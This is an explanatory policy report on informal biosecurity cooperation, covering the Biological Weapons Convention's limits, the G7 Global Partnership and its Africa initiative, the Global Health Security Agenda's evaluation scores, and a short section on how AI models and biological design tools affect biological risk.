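# Biosecurity cooperation outside the treaties: the Global Partnership, the Global Health Security Agenda and donor coalitions in the age of AI

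## What do the treaties leave for informal groupings to do?

Biosecurity cooperation is joint work by governments and other bodies to keep dangerous pathogens from causing harm through accident, theft or attack. Treaties supply the legal rules, but much of the daily work happens outside them, and most of the people who organise it do so through informal groupings. Richer states pay for safer laboratories in poorer ones, health ministries compare outbreak plans, and foundations back projects that no government has taken up.

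An informal grouping is a standing arrangement among states, sometimes with other bodies, based on political commitments rather than a treaty. Parliaments do not ratify it, and courts cannot enforce its members' promises. Some informal groupings are also minilateral, meaning they involve a small, chosen set of states. The Global Partnership (in full, the Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction) is both informal and minilateral, with 31 members led by the G7, a group of large industrial democracies. The Global Health Security Agenda (GHSA), a voluntary initiative to improve countries' capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, is informal but not minilateral, since more than 70 countries take part.

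### What the treaties provide

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It has 189 parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. Under Article I, parties may never make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful justification, or any weapon or equipment designed to deliver them. The ban depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden agents, so a culture of anthrax bacteria is lawful in a vaccine laboratory but not in a weapons plant. It covers newly designed organisms as fully as natural ones.

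That breadth makes the ban hard to police, because an inspector can't tell what a laboratory's owners intend by counting its equipment. The BWC has no verification system. Negotiations on a protocol to strengthen it began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001, as Richard Guthrie recounts in his bulletin from the Geneva talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). A party that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with that government or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Council's five permanent members, all BWC parties, each have a veto. Instead of undergoing inspections, governments submit yearly reports on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. The most reports submitted in any year is 113, which means two in every five parties submitted none, and nobody is responsible for checking the contents.

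The Biological Weapons Convention's entire permanent staff is a unit of four people in Geneva, one more than before 2022. They prepare meetings, collect the yearly reports and keep a database that matches requests for help with offers, according to a background document the unit wrote for a UN conference on the Middle East (BWC Implementation Support Unit, 2025). The parties share the costs on the UN's usual scale, and the sums are small. If they joined, Chad would pay about 64 dollars and Israel 11,922.

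Decisions under the BWC require consensus, so any participating state can block one by objecting. Guthrie points out that consensus rarely gives any delegation all it wants but can still work where each one judges that it gains more than it gives up. But a working group that the parties set up in 2022 to strengthen the treaty still had no agreed report with one session left, due to open on 7 December 2026.

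Even so, Guthrie credits the BWC with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading over the past half-century as many commentators had feared. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), contains a similar judgement on the treaty's fiftieth anniversary, that the norm against these weapons is strong but has proved difficult to turn into institutions that can act.

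The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more extensive institutions than the BWC. Its parties must each set up a national authority to administer the treaty at home, which BWC parties need not do. They also maintain the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has no equivalent for biology. Its inspectors visit declared chemical plants, and it has its own programme and budget, which the parties have adopted for 2026–2027 (OPCW, 2025).

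The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly all states through the World Health Organization (WHO), approach the problem as one of public health. If an outbreak could become an international emergency, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. Governments must also maintain a basic capacity for surveillance and response. The regulations apply whatever the origin of the disease, including deliberate release. They do not govern who may hold a pathogen or how securely it must be kept.

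### Rules, coordination and money

Making binding rules, coordinating policy and funding projects are three functions that call for different bodies, though discussions of biosecurity often conflate them. A grouping that performs one function well may be unable to perform the others.

A binding rule creates a legal duty that a government cannot simply drop. The BWC imposes such duties on its parties. In 2004 the UN Security Council imposed duties on all states through Resolution 1540, which requires every government to have laws to stop terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An informal grouping cannot impose legal duties. Its members can promise to pass a law, and other members can embarrass them if they don't.

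Coordinating policy means that governments agree to take similar measures while each keeps its own authority. The Australia Group, an informal grouping of some forty exporting states, is the standard example in this field. Its members keep common lists of pathogens and equipment that should need an export licence, and each applies the lists under its own law. Members can change such lists quickly because amendments don't need ratification, but the lists apply only where governments choose to use them.

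The treaties offer least when it comes to funding specific projects. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) sets out which instruments support each part of the regime against biological weapons. Export controls rest on an article of the BWC, Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group's lists and guidelines, but cooperation and assistance rest only on Article X of the BWC. In that article, states undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible, but it doesn't specify how much money is to be provided or who should provide it. The parties have been discussing a trust fund, but even that would now depend on voluntary contributions. According to CBW Events, India recalled at the August 2026 talks that the contributions were originally meant to be compulsory, but that this was dropped in the search for consensus.

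The functions are easy to confuse because the same names appear in all of them. UNODA services the meetings at which governments negotiate rules, and it is also an implementing partner, an organisation that carries out projects with a donor's money. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/494 of 11 March 2025* (2025) commits about €1.47 million to BWC work and entrusts that work to UNODA. Part of the money pays for training the officials who act as national contact points for the treaty, because requests for this training had exceeded the support unit's capacity and funds. Canada has committed more. The Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa* is a grant of 4.5 million dollars for legal help and training in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific from March 2026 to March 2029. So the treaty creates the duty,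 and a few willing donors pay a UN office for work that the treaty's own budget could not cover.

### From joining the treaty to locking the freezer

A country can join the BWC by depositing a document in London, Moscow or Washington. The treaty binds it from that day, with no waiting period or test of readiness. Its criminal code may still not prohibit holding a dangerous pathogen without good reason. The veterinary laboratory in its capital may keep anthrax samples from old livestock outbreaks in an ordinary freezer, with no up-to-date list of the tubes, and a dozen people may have a key to the room.

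Article IV of the BWC obliges each member government to take whatever national measures are necessary to prevent what the treaty forbids, but leaves the choice of measures to that government. UNODA explains that the treaty does not take effect in national law by itself. Until parliament passes a statute, a prosecutor may be unable to charge someone who steals pathogen samples with much more than ordinary theft. A foreign government could cite Article IV in a complaint, but that would not provide someone to draft the law or locks for the laboratory.

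Storing pathogens in a freezer raises both biosafety and biosecurity problems. Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure or release, such as a technician falling ill after a tube breaks. Biosecurity means preventing theft or deliberate misuse. A locked door and a good inventory serve both aims, though the two can conflict. For example, a sign on the door that names the pathogens inside protects cleaners but also lets a thief know what is there.

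Outsiders try to close this gap through capacity building, which means paying for laboratories, training, laws and surveillance in countries that lack them. For the imagined country, this might cover lawyers to help draft the statute, a secure store with reliable power, an inventory system and several years of training. A health minister dealing with measles and malaria has little reason to spend scarce money guarding anthrax that nobody has yet tried to steal, and much of the benefit of guarding it goes to people abroad, so there is a case for other states to pay. But donors may lose interest while the country still needs money for salaries and electricity.

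Comoros illustrates how early in this process many countries are. It became the 188th party to the BWC on 14 February 2025. In July it held a national workshop to introduce officials to the treaty and the yearly reports that parties submit. The workshop was part of a four-year UNODA project in Africa funded by the Global Partnership, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit. Passing laws, and then guarding pathogen stores, are much later steps. UNODA reports that several African parties had told the UN they needed this sort of help, and that when the Global Partnership launched an initiative on biological threats in Africa in 2020, the support unit asked it for funding.

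### How AI bears on biological risk

AI-enabled biological risk is the added chance of biological harm from AI systems that advise on, design or automate biological work. General-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, matter chiefly because they advise people. They explain methods and help to work out why an experiment failed, so they may replace some of the training that has limited how many people can do dangerous biology. They score far above human experts on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest flagship model a score of about 61% on a virology test with an expert baseline of 21.6%, counting only the questions it answered and with some safeguards switched off. What such scores mean in practice depends on uplift, which the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines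 as the measurable increase in a person's ability to cause biological harm with an AI system's help. The commission, an American policy panel, cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much stronger plans when they had a frontier model. The evidence from laboratory work is less clear, and Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) describes early results from trials of non-experts at the bench as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment from February, also leaves the size of the real-world effect open, because equipment, controlled materials and difficult procedures still hinder novices. The models have improved since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) puts the company's 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but is less reassuring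 about its current ones.

Biological design tools are specialised models that developers train on biological data such as genomes and protein structures. They give novices little guidance, but they can propose new molecules or genetic sequences to someone who knows what to ask for. One such model generated a heavily modified virus from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the virus infects bacteria, not people. Most of these tools are free to download, and a survey in the same report found that only 3% of 375 of them had any safeguards. The distinction between advisers and design tools is also weakening. AI agents can now operate design tools for a user, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can design proteins through reasoning and code, with laboratory evidence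 of binding to five targets. A design still has to be turned into physical material, and synthesis screening applies at that stage, when DNA and RNA suppliers check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. The BWC's ban applies however a weapon was developed, but these tools make it harder to enforce at home. Enforcement depends on the same laws, laboratories and trained staff that the imagined country lacks, and also on AI developers and DNA suppliers, though the treaty contains no direct instructions for them.

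### When the main groupings began

- **1985:** the Australia Group, on export controls.
- **1991:** the United States' Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the first large threat reduction programme, meaning a donor government's effort to secure dangerous materials and knowledge in other countries with their consent. It began with the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union.
- **2001:** the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nongovernmental organisation that also works on biological threats.
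- **2002:** the Global Partnership.
- **2014:** the GHSA.
- **2020:** the Global Partnership's Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa.
- **2024:** the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nongovernmental body in Geneva that works on synthesis screening.

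## How does the G7 Global Partnership work?

The Global Partnership is a forum in which donor governments compare plans and each pay for their own projects. Its members are 30 countries and the European Union. They work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, so biosecurity projects compete for money and attention with work on reactors, missiles and nerve agents.

### From Russia to the rest of the world

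The leaders of the G8 (today's G7 plus Russia) founded the Global Partnership in June 2002 at a summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Less than a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they wanted to keep terrorists from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In their statement, which the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto publishes, they committed to raising up to $20 billion over ten years for projects "initially in Russia". Their priorities included destroying chemical weapons, dismantling retired nuclear submarines, disposing of the material that fuels nuclear bombs and finding other work for weapons scientists. Governments could contribute by forgiving debt in exchange for spending on the programme.

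The pledge was nicknamed "10 plus 10 over 10" because the United States promised $10 billion over ten years and the other seven members, including Russia, promised another $10 billion. Little of the American half was new money. The Arms Control Association, a nongovernmental organisation in Washington, describes it as a continuation of what the United States already spent each year on Cooperative Threat Reduction and its offshoots. The pledge helped by bringing in other governments, since only a few had contributed before. Members have delivered more than $25 billion of programmes since the founding, according to the Mulroney Institute, a Canadian university institute. That total includes programmes from after the first ten years, so it doesn't show whether members met the pledge on time.

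Russia's chemical weapons were one of the original reasons for the Global Partnership. Russia had declared 40,000 tonnes, the largest stockpile in the world, and four fifths of it was nerve agents. Many members contributed money and equipment to destroy it, and the work ended in September 2017, according to the Global Partnership's *Chemical Weapons*. Foreign donors also needed legal terms for working at Russian sites. President Vladimir Putin agreed to give them the same site access, tax exemption and protection from liability claims that the United States already had, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *10 Plus 10 Over 10 Program*.

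The members expanded their work worldwide in 2008. In 2011, at Deauville in France, G8 leaders renewed the mandate without an end date, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Global Partnership on WMD*. In March 2014, the other seven members suspended Russia from the G8 over its annexation of Crimea and pulled out of the summit planned for Sochi, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Suspended From G8 Over Crimea Annexation* (2014). The last Russian chemical munitions were not destroyed until 2017.

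According to Chatham House's *Evaluation of the Global Partnership*, the partnership gave biosecurity higher priority from 2014 and made biological projects in Africa a focus from 2021. Since 2021 members have also supported Ukraine against CBRN threats and worked to counter disinformation.

The Global Partnership's *GPWG Annual Project Report (2018)* lists 31 members, including all the G7 countries, much of the rest of Europe, and others such as Chile, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Mexico and the Philippines. The list does not include Russia, China, India or any African country. Ukraine is a member and also receives help from other members. The Partnership still has 31 members, though France, which holds the presidency in 2026, wants to recruit more.

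### From proposal to project

The country that chairs the G7 also presides over the Global Partnership for the year and sets its priorities. Germany put biological threats first in 2022. Italy added chemical accidents and the financing of weapons programmes in 2024 (Davenport, 2024, *Global Partnership Identifies New Priorities*). In 2025, Canada focused on problems common to all the weapon types and launched a strategy on new technologies, including AI. These changes are mostly in emphasis. For example, Italy continued the biosecurity work in Africa that Japan had promoted in 2023.

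The Global Partnership says its members and implementing partners meet twice a year to review projects and discuss threats. In 2026 they met in Paris from 11 to 13 February and scheduled a second session for November, according to the International Science and Technology Center, an intergovernmental body that carries out projects for donors (ISTC, 2026). Four smaller groups handle biological security, chemical security, nuclear and radiological security, and problems that cut across them. Some outsiders have a formal role in these groups as "friend of the chair". In the biological group, which Portugal co-chairs, that role is held by an official of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency.

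Members pair donors with projects through a process they call matchmaking. Suppose an animal-health organisation wants to install inventory software in a country's veterinary laboratories so that staff know which tubes are in which freezer. It sends a proposal to the contacts for biological projects, and members can then read it on a closed web portal, as the Global Partnership's *Matchmaking* explains. If Denmark is interested, it settles the terms with the organisation and the host government, and pays from its own budget under its own laws. Other members may add money, fund the same work in a neighbouring country or ignore the proposal. Denmark can then include the project in its yearly report.

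In a real project of this kind run by Italy, an Italian veterinary institute installed software in laboratories in Kenya and Tanzania to record each sample's location, type and quantity. The samples included anthrax bacteria and Marburg virus. Italy listed about €627,000 for the whole project, which helped veterinary laboratories in eight African countries.

The Global Partnership has no common fund, and its published rules don't provide for any vote that could oblige a member to pay. Each member commits its own resources and follows its own priorities. One unwilling member therefore cannot block another's project the way a single state can block a decision under the BWC's consensus rule. But a project that every member considers important will not happen if none of them wants to pay for it. *A Message from Canada as Incoming GP President for 2025* describes the arrangement as "flexible by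 design" and credits it with letting members act quickly.

### Principles, guidelines and a small office

Members work from the Global Partnership's *Principles & Guidelines*, which they adopted at Kananaskis and updated in 2025. Under its seven principles, they undertake to strengthen the treaties against weapons of mass destruction, account for dangerous materials, protect the buildings that hold them, police borders and control exports. They also undertake to "minimize and secure holdings of dangerous biological pathogens and toxins", which can include destroying samples so that nobody can steal them. The last principle covers evolving threats and includes a clause on AI as a tool for threat reduction.

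The nine guidelines resemble the terms of a contract between a donor and a host country. Donors can visit the work sites and trace the money. Every project has milestones, and a donor can suspend or end a project that misses them. Recipients may use what they receive only for peaceful purposes and, unless the parties agree otherwise in writing, only for the project it was provided for. The host government exempts the aid from taxes, protects donors and their contractors from liability claims, and grants privileges and immunities to the donors' official representatives. Donors had to settle the same matters of taxes, liability and site access with Putin. A health ministry that wants some freezers and a training course may find these terms burdensome, but they give a donor's auditors a reason to approve the grant.

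The presidency changes every year, which makes it a weak basis for five-year projects. According to the Global Partnership, an outside evaluation by Chatham House, a London policy institute, listed limited continuity between presidencies as one of the weaknesses. Canada set up a Coordination Unit in 2025 to carry work over from one president to the next. The unit is also the first point of contact for outsiders with general questions about matchmaking, who can reach it at a Gmail address. At the end of its presidency, Canada reported that changes to the portal had made matchmaking "more efficient and transparent", according to the Global Partnership.

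### What the yearly figures count

Each year, members send in lists of their projects, and the presidency publishes them together. The totals below are from the Global Partnership's *GP Annex*.

| Year | Projects | Approximate value (US dollars) | Members reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 295 | 1.1 billion | 18 |
| 2019 | 182 | 534 million | not stated |
| 2020 | 245 | 669 million | 14 |
| 2021 | 181 | 477 million | 10 |
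| 2022 | 282 | 2.1 billion | 17 |
| 2023 | 319 | 2.0 billion | 25 |
| 2024 | 424 | 1.92 billion | 18 |
| 2025 | 344 | 3.13 billion | 15 |

The reported value rose more than sixfold between 2021 and 2025, but members' efforts may not have grown as much. Only ten members reported in 2021, so missing reports may account for much of that year's low figure. The number of reporting members doesn't fully explain the totals, though, because the record total in 2025 came from 15 members, ten fewer than in 2023. A few very large projects, or one large donor's choice of what to list, probably affect the total more than a dozen small donors combined. The Global Partnership posted two versions of the report for 2024, one labelled as including Germany and the EU, which suggests that these two large donors submitted their entries late.

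Members report project values in different ways. In the 2018 report, some listed the whole budget of a project lasting several years, while Sweden often listed one year's spending. A British and Italian research network on epidemics in Africa is listed at almost €10 million for 2018 to 2022. If a project like that appears at full value in each year's report, the same money is counted five times. Japan listed a training programme as a contribution in kind, with no value. The United States listed about $95 million for converting research reactors to a safer fuel, but only about $17.5 million of that supported work with other countries. The value column adds up to roughly $12 billion over eight years, but that total is not a reliable measure of money spent.

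The totals are also a poor measure of work on biology. Nearly half of the 344 projects in 2025 concerned nuclear and radiological security, more than 100 concerned biological threats and 56 concerned chemical threats, according to *France Announces Priorities for Global Partnership* (Davenport, 2026). The year before, 153 of 424 projects concerned biosecurity, according to *Canada Announces Global Partnership Goals* (Davenport, 2025). These figures count projects, and a single nuclear site can cost more than many training courses, so a jump in the yearly total may be unrelated to work on pathogens.

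The biological category is also loose. Denmark's 2018 entry for Kenya is clearly about biosecurity. The five-year, $2.3 million programme surveyed 86 laboratories, helped officials draft a law and a list of controlled agents, and ran university workshops for about 500 students and staff. Sweden's entries in the same report include about €1.4 million for an insect research centre in Nairobi whose mission is to relieve poverty and improve food supplies and health. Research on disease-carrying insects is useful, but it is only distantly related to keeping dangerous pathogens secure.

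### The Biosecurity Deliverables

Members have a set of shared aims for their biological projects, which they call the Biosecurity Deliverables and revised in November 2025. The Global Partnership's *Biological Security* gives five aims, here in plainer words:

- to secure and keep track of materials that someone could turn into biological weapons
- to prevent, prepare for, detect and disrupt the deliberate misuse of biological agents
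- to identify, confirm and respond to biological attacks quickly, both within countries and between them
- to reinforce the BWC and other rules against biological weapons
- to promote safe and responsible conduct so that fewer risks arise in the first place

These are directions of work rather than finished products, despite the name. They help donors choose among proposals and help applicants explain why a project belongs in the Global Partnership rather than an ordinary aid budget. Italy's sample-tracking software fits the first aim, and help with drafting laws fits the fourth.

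The third aim overlaps most with public health. The laboratory that identifies an attack is usually the one that identifies measles or cholera, and in the first days of an outbreak nobody may know whether it is natural. Members have accepted the overlap, and their documents refer repeatedly to natural, accidental or deliberate threats. The overlap gives health ministers with little interest in biological weapons a reason to take part, because their countries get better disease surveillance. It also makes it harder to say how much of the money is spent on security.

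### The Africa initiative

Through the Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA), members are trying to direct many separate biological projects towards needs they have agreed with African partners. SIMBA grew out of a biosafety and biosecurity programme that Africa CDC began in 2018 with Canada's foreign ministry and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Kebede and James report in *Global Partnership led Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)* that 81% of African Union countries had no biosecurity policy, according to an index published in 2019.

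The Global Partnership and African officials worked out the plan for the initiative at an online conference in November 2020, where the Partnership and Africa CDC also agreed to maintain an informal dialogue. A second conference, in November 2021, targeted members of parliament, because only they can pass laws and approve budgets. It produced six principles, which *Engaging Public Representatives in Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (Global Partnership, 2021) lists in full. The first calls for laws on biosafety, biosecurity and non-proliferation, guided by an Africa CDC framework. The others cover national oversight of the life sciences, laboratories that countries can keep running, early warning of outbreaks, safer handling of samples and cooperation with international bodies.

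Two of the principles address problems that donors often overlook. One is that regional centres should train people to maintain and calibrate laboratory equipment, because safety cabinets soon stop protecting people if nobody can service them. The other is that countries should combine and reduce their stores of dangerous samples where they can, including samples left over from outbreaks.

In October 2022, under Germany's presidency, members pledged to step up the initiative's work, and the first large projects took shape that year. The initiative originally had four working groups, each with one chair from the Global Partnership and one from Africa. According to the Global Partnership's *Signature Initiative to Mitigate Biological Threats in Africa (SIMBA)*, it now has two, one on biosecurity and disease surveillance and the other on non-proliferation and enforcement. The initiative also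 has a separate coordination office at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute.

### Who pays and who does the work

The Africa initiative has no budget of its own either. The Global Partnership's *Ongoing Projects* lists nine projects running from 2025 onwards, with a warning that the list is incomplete. Canada is a donor to six of them. It announced $14 million for biosecurity work under the initiative in November 2023, and Kebede and James credit Canada with a large part of the support. The table shows five of the listed projects and a police programme from the Global Partnership's *SIMBA Project Updates* (2026).

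| Project | Members that pay | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Health Security Partnership, on disease surveillance | Canada, United Kingdom | WHO, Africa CDC, Robert Koch Institute |
| BWC membership and national laws, 2022–2026 | Canada, Italy, United Kingdom, United States | UNODA |
| Police training against biological crime, five years from 2023 | Canada, France, United Kingdom, United States | INTERPOL |
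| University degree in biosafety and biosecurity, Kenya | Canada | Masinde Muliro University, International Federation of Biosafety Associations |
| Regional centre of excellence for southern Africa | Canada | South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases |
| Mobile veterinary laboratories, Tanzania | Finland | Finnish military medicine centre, Tanzania's veterinary laboratory agency |

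The UNODA project in the second row paid for the workshop in Comoros. Its money comes from four governments that each chose to take part, though people call it a Global Partnership project.

Some of the work is older than the initiative. Finland's project in Tanzania started in 2014 and had already equipped five regional veterinary laboratories for genetic testing before its current phase began in 2025. Germany's development bank has funded a programme for West African laboratories since 2018, which the West African Health Organization runs. The programme has spent more than €20 million on equipment and supplies, and nine of its laboratories have gained international accreditation. The Global Partnership reports on it in its news about the initiative and describes it as closely aligned with the initiative's aims. Listing such work helps donors avoid paying for the same thing twice, but not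 everything on the list is a result of the initiative, since some of it would have happened anyway.

### The Health Security Partnership

The Health Security Partnership to Strengthen Disease Surveillance in Africa is the clearest example of joint work under the initiative. It began in 2023 in the Gambia, Mali, Morocco, Namibia, South Africa and Tunisia, and Rwanda joined for a second phase, from 2025 to 2028. Canada and Germany backed the project at the start, according to the Global Partnership's *Background*. The listed donors are now Canada and the United Kingdom, though Germany's Robert Koch Institute still does much of the work.

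Its deliveries in 2026 were practical and fairly small. In May the Robert Koch Institute installed a workstation and data storage at Morocco's national hygiene institute in Rabat, gave a powerful laptop to a second institute and upgraded a system in Tunis. The laboratories can now analyse viral and bacterial genomes themselves. Eight people trained in Rabat on viruses including influenza, and five trained in Tunis on bacteria that cause hospital infections. Other courses, in Johannesburg in March and Tunis in May, taught health officials to spot early signs of an outbreak using many sources of information.

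The project also tries to get health officials and soldiers working together, since an army may learn of an unusual illness at a remote border post before the health ministry does. Military and security officials took part for the first time at a review meeting in Johannesburg in April 2026, where the 45 participants agreed that many countries still lack a regular way for the two sides to share information. Distrust of foreign laboratories is another obstacle. The Global Partnership's *Mapping Russian Biological Disinformation Targeting African Audiences* identifies South Africa, one of the seven partner countries, as a main target of false stories about these laboratories.

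### What the other projects have delivered

INTERPOL's programme covers ten countries, three of them in Africa. In December 2025 it taught trainers from Tunisia's customs service, police and laboratories to recognise the signs of a biological incident. In March 2026 it held its last workshop of the current cycle in Nigeria, on foreign fighters who might use biological agents. In April it trained Moroccan instructors to work at contaminated crime scenes, and it scheduled a final exercise in Morocco for September. Unlike many capacity-building projects, the programme includes an evaluation in each country after the training ends.

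The degree in Kenya is meant to address the shortage of people who could run a secure laboratory after foreign trainers leave. In 2026, six of its students did placements in Tanzania, where they learned how laboratories keep track of pathogens and process infectious samples. Canada has renewed its support for two more years. The profession is still fragile because it depends on one foreign ministry's grants, but training graduates has a more lasting effect than a four-day workshop once a grant ends.

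Kebede and James gave the fullest account of results in March 2025. By then the African Union had issued a model law on biosafety and biosecurity, and 12 countries had adopted it. More than 200 specialists had earned certificates in subjects such as waste management and safety cabinet maintenance, and Africa CDC had designated centres of excellence in southern, eastern and western Africa. During a Marburg virus outbreak in Rwanda, organisers used existing course materials to train people quickly and sent out experts who had already trained. Kebede and James both chaired working groups of the initiative, so they have a stake in it. They also cite a 20% rise in Nigeria's score on an international health review, based on unpublished data. The number of countries that have adopted the law is easier to check, but they still need inspectors to enforce it.

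An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo strained preparations in Africa in 2026. By 1 July, WHO had reported 1,460 confirmed cases, including 452 deaths. According to a Global Partnership news article about the initiative, the Congolese authorities did not recognise the outbreak early enough to contain it immediately. Congo is not one of the seven countries in the Health Security Partnership. Laboratory staff from Kinshasa, Goma and Bukavu had attended a biosecurity course that February, but it dealt mainly with guarding specimens and planning for laboratory emergencies, which would not have helped a clinic identify the first patients.

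## How does the Global Health Security Agenda work?

The Congolese authorities recognised their 2026 Ebola outbreak too late to contain it immediately, and the GHSA exists largely to help countries avoid that kind of delay. Its members set common targets for outbreak preparedness, measure countries against them and offer each other help. The GHSA deals with outbreaks of every origin, so biosecurity is one of its many subjects, along with vaccines, antibiotic resistance and animal diseases.

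### Why governments started it

Governments launched the GHSA in February 2014 to speed up work that the International Health Regulations already required of them. Under the regulations, governments reported on their own progress, and poorer ones often lacked the means to comply. The West African Ebola epidemic can't have prompted the launch, because WHO didn't announce it until the following month. WordDisk's *Global Health Security Agenda*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, credits the idea to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

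Sources differ on how many founders the Global Health Security Agenda had. In the framework for its second phase, the Global Health Security Agenda (2018) put the number at nearly 30 countries and international organisations. Its website gives 14 founding members, and WordDisk gives 44 countries.

The GHSA added political pressure to the regulations but no legal duties. It involved more ministries, including agriculture, defence, finance and police, and tried to make outbreaks a priority for heads of government. Its most lasting contribution is probably the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), in which outside experts help to score a country's readiness. According to Devex's *The future of the Global Health Security Agenda*, experts often count the JEE among the GHSA's biggest achievements because it replaced self-reporting with independent, though voluntary, assessments. Countries had completed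 113 of them when the article appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO now leads the evaluations, so the GHSA depends on another organisation for its main measuring tool.

### Three phases and a target

At meetings in Helsinki, Jakarta and Washington in 2014, members divided the work into eleven action packages, which are working groups of countries and organisations that each take on one capacity, such as laboratories or immunisation. The first phase had no secretariat, so whichever country held the chair that year did the paperwork. The yearly handover made it hard to keep records and contacts. Some action packages brought experts together, while others became inactive.

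Ministers meeting in Uganda in October 2017 extended the GHSA to 2024. The framework for this second phase, GHSA 2024, enlarged the steering group, provided for a small secretariat and set a numerical target. By 2024, more than 100 countries that had completed an evaluation were to make plans, find money and start work on their weaknesses, and to improve to a level called "demonstrated capacity" in at least five technical areas.

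By 2023 only 58 countries had reached that level in five areas, according to the Global Health Security Agenda's *Progress to the GHSA 2028 Target*. Ministers had already agreed to a third phase, from January 2024 to December 2028, in a declaration adopted in Seoul (Global Health Security Agenda, 2022).

The current target is for more than 100 countries to reach demonstrated capacity in five or more areas by 2028, going by scores from the JEE and the other tools for monitoring the International Health Regulations. The number of countries and the required level are the same as in the previous target, but the deadline is four years later. The wording no longer includes the steps on planning and raising money.

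A country may count any five areas toward the target, so it can qualify without doing anything about biosecurity. It can also qualify without improving, because the count includes every country with high enough scores. In 2017, 32 countries already qualified.

### How a country gets its scores

The JEE's third edition covers 19 technical areas, from food safety to radiation emergencies. A government volunteers for an evaluation and first grades itself. A team of outside experts then visits, reviews the evidence with officials and agrees with them on a score for each indicator. The scores are one (no capacity), two (limited), three (developed), four (demonstrated) and five (sustainable). The higher scores depend partly on whether the country can keep a system running.

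Biosafety and biosecurity form one technical area with two indicators. The first covers whether a country has a whole-of-government system for human health, animal health and agriculture. The second covers training and practice in the same sectors. The GHSA averages the indicators in each area, and a country needs an average of at least four to pass. A country that scores five for its system and three for its training would therefore pass.

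Years can pass between evaluations, so the GHSA updates the scores from other sources. For 16 areas it uses governments' annual self-reports to WHO. For the other three it uses the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative publishes with partners. It converts both from a 100-point scale to the JEE's five-point scale. Biosafety and biosecurity are among the 16, so after a country's first JEE, its GHSA biosecurity score comes from its own government's reports. The yearly update therefore partly restores the reliance on self-reporting that the JEE was meant to end.

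The GHSA acknowledges these limits, describing the method as "not intended to be a rigorous analysis". The number of countries meeting the target fell between 2020 and 2021, probably because the JEE's indicators changed rather than because countries became less capable. Haiti and South Sudan each appear just one area short of the target, which suggests that a country could meet it with a very weak health system.

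### From a score to a locked freezer

The JEE's goal for biosafety and biosecurity, which a Global Health Security Agenda fact sheet reproduces, is for countries to identify their dangerous pathogens and keep them secure in as few facilities as possible. The goal also covers laws, laboratory licensing and training. The imagined country with anthrax in an ordinary freezer would score badly on the first indicator even if its hospital laboratories were excellent, because the indicator also covers animal health.

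Once the evaluators and officials agree on a score, such as a two, the government writes a national action plan for health security, which turns the evaluation's findings into tasks with costs and priorities. One task might be to set up an inventory and a secure store for the veterinary laboratory. A donor can take on that task, and if the work succeeds, the government can report a higher score the next year.

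Published cases follow this path only in outline. Bangladesh completed a JEE in 2016, helped develop a national action plan and introduced biosafety and biosecurity practices in its national public health laboratories, according to the Global Health Security Agenda's *What are GHSA Stories of Impact?*. The account includes no scores from before or after and names no donor for the laboratory work, so it can't show that the evaluation led to the improvement.

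Ethiopia launched its second national action plan for health security in October 2025 with support from the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for preparedness in poorer countries, as FAO's *Ethiopia launches the National Action Plan for Health Security* (2025) reports. The plan builds on one from 2019 and uses the 7-1-7 measure, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *Ethiopia’s new National Action Plan for Health Security*. That measure gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one to notify the authorities and seven to complete the first response.

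The White House's *2024 GHS Progress Report* (2024) says the United States matched its spending in partner countries to gaps it identified mainly through WHO's evaluation and reporting tools. It also aimed for each partner to demonstrate capacity in at least five areas, the same threshold the GHSA uses. Other donors can support biosecurity work without a Joint External Evaluation (JEE) score. For example, the World Organisation for Animal Health and INTERPOL held a training in Tanzania in April 2026 that taught vets and police from nine countries to investigate suspicious biological events, according to the Global Partnership's *SIMBA project updates July 2026* (2026).

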